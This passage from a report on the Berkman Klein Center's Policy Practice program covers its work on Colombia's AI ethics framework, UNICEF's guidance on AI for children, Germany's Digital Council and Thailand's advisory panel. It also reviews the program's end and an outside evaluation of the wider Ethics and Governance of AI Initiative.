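Ulrich Astaiza, a law lecturer at the Universidad Autónoma del Cauca, made the sharpest objection. He found the framework interesting and advanced but complained that nobody could enforce it. Colombian lawyers who break their profession's ethical code face penalties from a reprimand to losing the right to practice, and he wanted Congress to pass a code with sanctions for people who build AI. Guio Español answered, in effect, that a country should learn from voluntary principles before it writes binding rules. That order is sensible if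 somebody collects the evidence, but without a duty to report, a government may know little more after several years than it did at the start.

The civil society group Fundación Karisma asked the government to explain the purpose of its AI rules, with evidence, and to show how they met Colombia's own needs.

The framework reached some officials. In a booklet, Bogotá's health department passed on the framework's advice to educate everyone involved with AI about ethics and to inspect systems continually (Secretaría Distrital de Salud de Bogotá, 2023). The framework was not binding, but according to a summary by the Universidad de los Andes, a 2021 presidential directive required national executive agencies to document decisions, manage risks and ensure transparency in their AI projects.

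### Colombian policy since 2022

In February 2025, under Duque's successor, Gustavo Petro, the council approved a new national AI policy, document 4144. It has six strategic areas, with ethics and governance first, and includes a plan to update the Ethical Framework. CONPES (2025) acknowledged progress since 2019 but found that Colombia still had little capacity to research, develop and adopt AI, or to use it ethically and sustainably. This is a discouraging finding about the period in which BKC advised the country, although a framework and a nine-month Mission could hardly have built that capacity by themselves.

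The government has since moved toward more specific instructions and, possibly, binding law. A bill introduced in July 2025 would sort AI systems into four risk levels and apply to everyone involved in a system's life cycle, according to the OECD's *Misión de Expertos de Inteligencia Artificial* page. In October, UNESCO published *Colombia* (López Ardila, Arciniegas Gómez and Suárez Gómez, 2025), an assessment of how ready the country is to use AI ethically, prepared with the presidency's support.

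Public bodies also have newer guidance. The Gobierno de Colombia's *Uso responsable de la IA* is an ethical guide based on the principles of the OECD, the United Nations and UNESCO. In December 2025 the technology ministry (MinTIC) added more technical rules on protecting information in AI systems, the *Lineamientos de Seguridad y Privacidad de la Información* (2025). In early 2026 Colombia still had no comprehensive AI law.

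## Other public partners, the later years and the outside evaluation

Besides Colombia, the program's public partners included UNICEF, Germany and Thailand. The program's own role in these cases is harder to establish, because Gasser, Cortesi and their colleagues also advised governments and UN agencies in their own names.

### Two publications by UNICEF

In 2019 UNICEF announced that it would lead the writing of guidance on AI and children. The Internet Governance Forum's *Developing policy guidelines for AI and child rights* (2019) lists BKC, the engineers' association IEEE and the World Economic Forum among its outside partners. UNICEF planned to share a draft in June 2020 but released it that September.

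UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020) lists four authors in its acknowledgements, two from UNICEF and two from outside organizations, but none from BKC. Cortesi and Gasser sat on the eleven-member advisory board, and Budish and Alexa Hasse, a research associate at BKC, commented during the review. BKC's notice, *Draft Policy Guidance on AI for Children* (2020), credits this help to "community members" rather than the Policy Practice, though BKC includes the notice on the program's page. BKC's earlier research may have mattered as much as the comments, since UNICEF lists the center's 2019 report on young people and AI among the works it built on.

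UNICEF had reviewed 19 national AI strategies and found little in them about how AI would affect children. To prepare its own guidance, it held five workshops with more than 200 participants from 39 countries and consulted almost 250 children in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. The draft guidance sets nine requirements for governments and companies, such as protecting children's privacy and letting them know how AI affects them. UNICEF also provided a roadmap for policymakers and a planning canvas for software teams. It took public comments until 16 October and planned a revised version for 2021, according to its *Policy Guidance on AI for Children* page.

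The requirements are based on three aims: protecting children, providing for their needs and empowering them to take part. The Colombian roundtable took up the same aims two months later, so the program may have passed them from one partner to the other. But UNICEF took the aims from the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the experts at the Colombian meeting presumably also knew.

The Policy Practice had a clearer part in UNICEF's manifesto on children's data, published on 20 May 2021. Through the program and Youth and Media, BKC held a consultation on a draft with UNICEF and the Digital Asia Hub, a Hong Kong research organization that BKC had helped set up. Seventeen experts worked on the manifesto. The Berkman Klein Center's *Youth and Media, BKC Policy Practice inform UNICEF report on Children’s Data* (2021) identifies Gasser, Emma Day and Malavika Jayaram as the three affiliated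 with the center.

The manifesto has ten action points. The first is to reduce surveillance of children and the use of algorithms to profile their behavior, as Burns, who contributed to the manifesto, explained in *The UNICEF Manifesto on better governance of children's data* (2021). BKC has not said which points changed because of the consultation. As in Colombia, the hosts collected comments on a text that some of them had helped write. Jayaram, for example, also ran the Digital Asia Hub.

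### Germany's Digital Council

Angela Merkel's government set up Germany's Digital Council in August 2018, after the coalition parties promised one in a single line of their 177-page agreement. The government appointed Gasser to the council. The Policy Practice's own contribution was a case study of how the council worked, which BKC published on 28 April 2021.

*German Digital Council* (Budish, Gasser and Eigen, 2021) draws on interviews with council members and with officials in Merkel's Chancellery who had worked closely with the council. German commissions usually give each interest group a seat, but the Chancellery itself chose independent experts for this one, and some of the groups it left out complained. The council had ten members, one of whom left early. It met Merkel and key ministers in confidence at least twice a year. It trained senior officials and helped with particular projects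 instead of publishing reports.

One project was a law to connect Germany's public registers, so that citizens would not have to keep submitting the same documents on paper. The governing parties had been unable to agree on it because of data protection concerns. Council members held well over 200 discussions with ministries and politicians from both sides, and parliament then passed a bill that uses the tax number as a common identifier.

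The people interviewed believed the council had made a difference, but they had trouble demonstrating it. Members tried to set measurable objectives and gave up. They could count 50 officials trained in digital skills, for instance, but that number would not measure what the officials did with the training. The council also tracked ministers' promises on slides, marking them red, yellow or green. It had no staff to check progress, so it relied on the ministries' reports, which one official said were sometimes inaccurate. Ministers would also make a commitment at a meeting and then not tell their ministries about it.

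From this experience Budish and his co-authors drew seven lessons for governments considering a similar council:

- Find out whether senior officials support the idea, and what mandate the council will have.
- Choose members whose perspectives the government does not already hear.
- Build a team that can learn and settle its disagreements.
- Pick the leader with care. Members gave much of the credit to their chair, Katrin Suder, who spoke with each of them before every meeting.
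- Arrange how the council will deal with ministries and hold them to their promises.
- Decide what success and failure would look like.
- Accept that a council can only advise.

Most of this would apply to any advisory body. The detail about what went wrong is more valuable, because the council met in private and outsiders could not have learned it otherwise.

Budish and colleagues disclose that the council informally invited the study, that nobody paid for it, and that Gasser was a council member. They state that their work is not an impartial assessment, but argue that an impartial one would offer other governments "scant additional guidance" because so much depended on German circumstances. This is hard to accept, because many ministries were skeptical of the council at first, and a government thinking of copying it would want to hear from them directly. The interviews covered only people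 who had belonged to the council or worked closely with it.

### Thailand's advisory panel

The work in Thailand is the least documented. BKC says the Policy Practice supported Thai officials, but none of the 15 dated items on the program's page is about Thailand.

The relationship goes back at least to 9 January 2020, when Gasser was scheduled to speak about trends in AI regulation at a workshop in Bangkok. The Digital Asia Hub's agenda lists BKC and Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) as partners. Fieseler (2020) reported in *Workshop on the Governance of Next Gen Technologies* that the event brought together Thai and foreign experts on AI, algorithms and big data.

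ETDA's executive director later invited several BKC staff members and associates to join a new International Policy Advisory Panel, which was to begin with digital finance, health and government services. BKC describes the panel under a separate project, Advising Governments, and does not mention the Policy Practice there. ETDA's *International Policy Advisory Panel* page lists nine members, who advise the agency's AI Governance Center. Cortesi is the only one listed with a post at BKC, although Christian Fieseler and Kerstin Vokinger are BKC faculty associates. Another member, Peter Parycek, had served with Gasser on the German council.

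According to OpenGov Asia, Gasser chaired the panel's second meeting, which reviewed a draft guideline for executives. The draft covered who in an organization is responsible for AI, how AI fits the organization's goals, and how staff should run the systems. The members paid particular attention to healthcare.

According to GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*, ETDA's head announced in June 2026 that AI guidelines for state agencies would become mandatory once approved. It is unclear how much of the panel's advice they retain. A Thailand4 notice from the same month still names Gasser as the panel's chair, so the agency evidently values his help, but he now gives it as a dean at the Technical University of Munich (TUM).

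### The same format for other problems

BKC described its pandemic program, Digital Pandemic Response, in almost the same words it used for the Policy Practice, including "small, agile teams". Gasser led it with Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of BKC, and Margaret Bourdeaux of Harvard Medical School. The Ford, Hewlett and MacArthur foundations funded it. Its working group included employees of Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and a member of the American Civil Liberties Union in Massachusetts, according to the center's July 2020 announcement, *BKC Policy Practice*.

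The team started with digital contact tracing, the use of phones and data to find people exposed to the virus. It then moved away from technology, advising US states in November 2020 on tracing clusters of infections back to their source and, by March 2021, writing about air quality in schools and support for people in quarantine. The Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Policy Practice* project page has 26 items, the last from May 2021. The format could evidently adapt to its partners' needs, at least in an emergency when foundations were willing to pay.

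In the summer of 2021 BKC ran a three-week clinic for the city of Helsinki. The clinic was part of the Ethics of Digitalization, a joint project of several research centers, and not of the Policy Practice, although Gasser, Cortesi and Nagy worked on it. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Policy Research Clinic Policy Paper* (2021), the city was developing software for its vocational schools that would send students automated notifications, predict which of them needed help, and give teachers more information about students' skills and well-being.

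A dozen early-career scholars worked with the city and its contractor, the AI transparency company Saidot. They received no student data, not even anonymized records, so they could not test whether the predictions were accurate or fair. Helsinki's guidelines added a difficulty because they prohibit the city from categorizing students by metadata, and software for identifying students at risk has to categorize them in some way.

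The scholars designed procedures instead. In the Berkman Klein Center's *A New Approach to Experiential Learning* (2021), Nagy described this choice as deliberate, arguing that the people affected should be able to shape the system and that outsiders working alone would miss too much. One team worked out how human oversight could fit into the city's existing administration, matched the design to European legal and ethical requirements, and sketched a website where the public could see how the software worked and respond. The other team adapted a method from Catalonia into a four-phase process for involving the public, and marked which steps were essential and which depended on circumstances.

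Franziska Poszler, a doctoral candidate who took part, saw a trade-off between involving people and introducing the software quickly. She thought participation was especially important in schools because families cannot avoid a system that public education uses. In September 2021, BKC released the materials for other cities to use, announcing them in *Open Access Resources for AI in Schools* (2021). It has not reported whether Helsinki adopted any of them.

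### The change of name and the end of the program

The program was still called "BKC Policy Practice: AI" in December 2020 and in the Modulate toolkit of January 2021, but BKC's own listing for the toolkit already left out "AI". By April the German case study introduced the program as the "BKC Policy Practice", for questions about technology and society. BKC gave no reason for the change. The longer name had distinguished the program from its sister program on the pandemic, which was winding down. The shorter name also suited the German study, which is more about running a digital government than about AI.

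The program lost its two central figures at about the same time. The German case study already refers to Budish's post at BKC in the past tense. Gasser was still executive director that April, but in August BKC identified him only as a Harvard law professor and co-lead of the international network of centers. He then continued his career in Munich.

After the UNICEF notice of May 2021, the Berkman Klein Center lists nothing for the program until August 2022, when it added two items. One reports the end of Colombia's AI Expert Mission. The other, dated 24 August, is the last dated item on the program's page and gives recommendations for a US national action plan on responsible business conduct in the technology sector. The recommendations came from a consultation that BKC held with an outside partner. BKC also lists this item under Advising Governments, so it is uncertain how involved the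 Policy Practice was.

BKC gives neither an end date for the program nor a reason for closing it. The departures are the most likely cause, since the engagements depended on a few people and their contacts. A loss of funding may also have contributed, since the center's grants from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative had ended by then.

BKC now also lists Advising Governments as a past project, though its page still describes several efforts as current. Guio Español was helping Brazil's data protection authority design a sandbox, a supervised setting for studying how generative AI uses personal data. He and Lionel Brossi were advising Chile's science ministry on training people to work with AI, while Cortesi was looking at child safety technology with France. From Munich, Gasser helped ETDA and the Digital Asia Hub's Thai branch design an AI Governance Clinic. TUM's *Insights from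 Building an AI Governance Clinic in Thailand* explains that the clinic was created because abstract principles are difficult to put into practice, especially where resources are short, a reason that could also apply to the Policy Practice.

### The evaluation of the wider Initiative

No outside evaluation of the Policy Practice seems to exist. The nearest thing is Caribou Digital's 2022 study of the Initiative. The Miami Foundation, which managed the Initiative's money, commissioned it in August 2021. Etulain and colleagues reviewed more than 200 documents, held 30 interviews and sent a survey to 37 grantees, of whom only eight replied. All but two interviews were with grantees, BKC or the Media Lab, and many of the documents were grantees' own proposals and reports. The Initiative had never written down how its activities were supposed to produce results, so the evaluators had to reconstruct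 this afterwards.

Ten grantees, about one in four, linked specific changes in policy or practice to their work. One of the best-supported cases involves Sandra Wachter's research on why fairness cannot be automated, which she discussed in a 2020 talk at BKC. Amazon added a bias test to its software for building AI systems and publicly credited the research. The talk probably contributed little to this, since Wachter and her co-authors worked at Oxford with their own grant from the Initiative.

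Many of the public-sector changes that Etulain and colleagues describe were local and in the United States. Eight Massachusetts cities and towns banned government face surveillance after a campaign by the ACLU, and New York's city council required the police to publish rules for their surveillance tools. The evaluators write in their summary that all the changes were local and in the United States, but the body of the evaluation includes exceptions. Canada's government proposed impact assessments for automated decision systems, following work by the research institute AI Now. Massachusetts changed state legislation on tools that predict a defendant's behavior before trial, in line with advice from BKC and the Media Lab. The evaluators also count the OECD's AI principles among the changes.

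The OECD example is one of several that rest on BKC's own reports to its funders. BKC's share of the money appears only in an annex, which puts it at $8.3 million, more than any other grantee received. BKC reported that its guidance to the OECD's expert group had resulted in the principles. That claim is too strong, because the group had dozens of members and the OECD then reworked their proposals. The evaluators' source is also a BKC report from January 2019, four months before the countries adopted the principles. BKC's claim to have informed UNICEF's guidance is sounder, because UNICEF acknowledges the help. The center also claimed influence on Germany's AI strategy through the Digital Council. Budish and his co-authors later described the council's part in a national data strategy, but their examples do not include the AI strategy.

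The evaluation by Etulain and colleagues does not discuss the Policy Practice, the Modulate case or Colombia's framework. It lists a "case study toolkit for Ethical AI" among BKC's educational resources, which may refer to the cases that came out of the closed workshops. Its warning about private advice is more relevant to the program. Companies rarely tell researchers what they have changed, and confidentiality agreements can keep researchers from reporting what they know, so some effects probably went uncounted. For future projects, the evaluators recommended agreeing on a few specific measures before the work begins.
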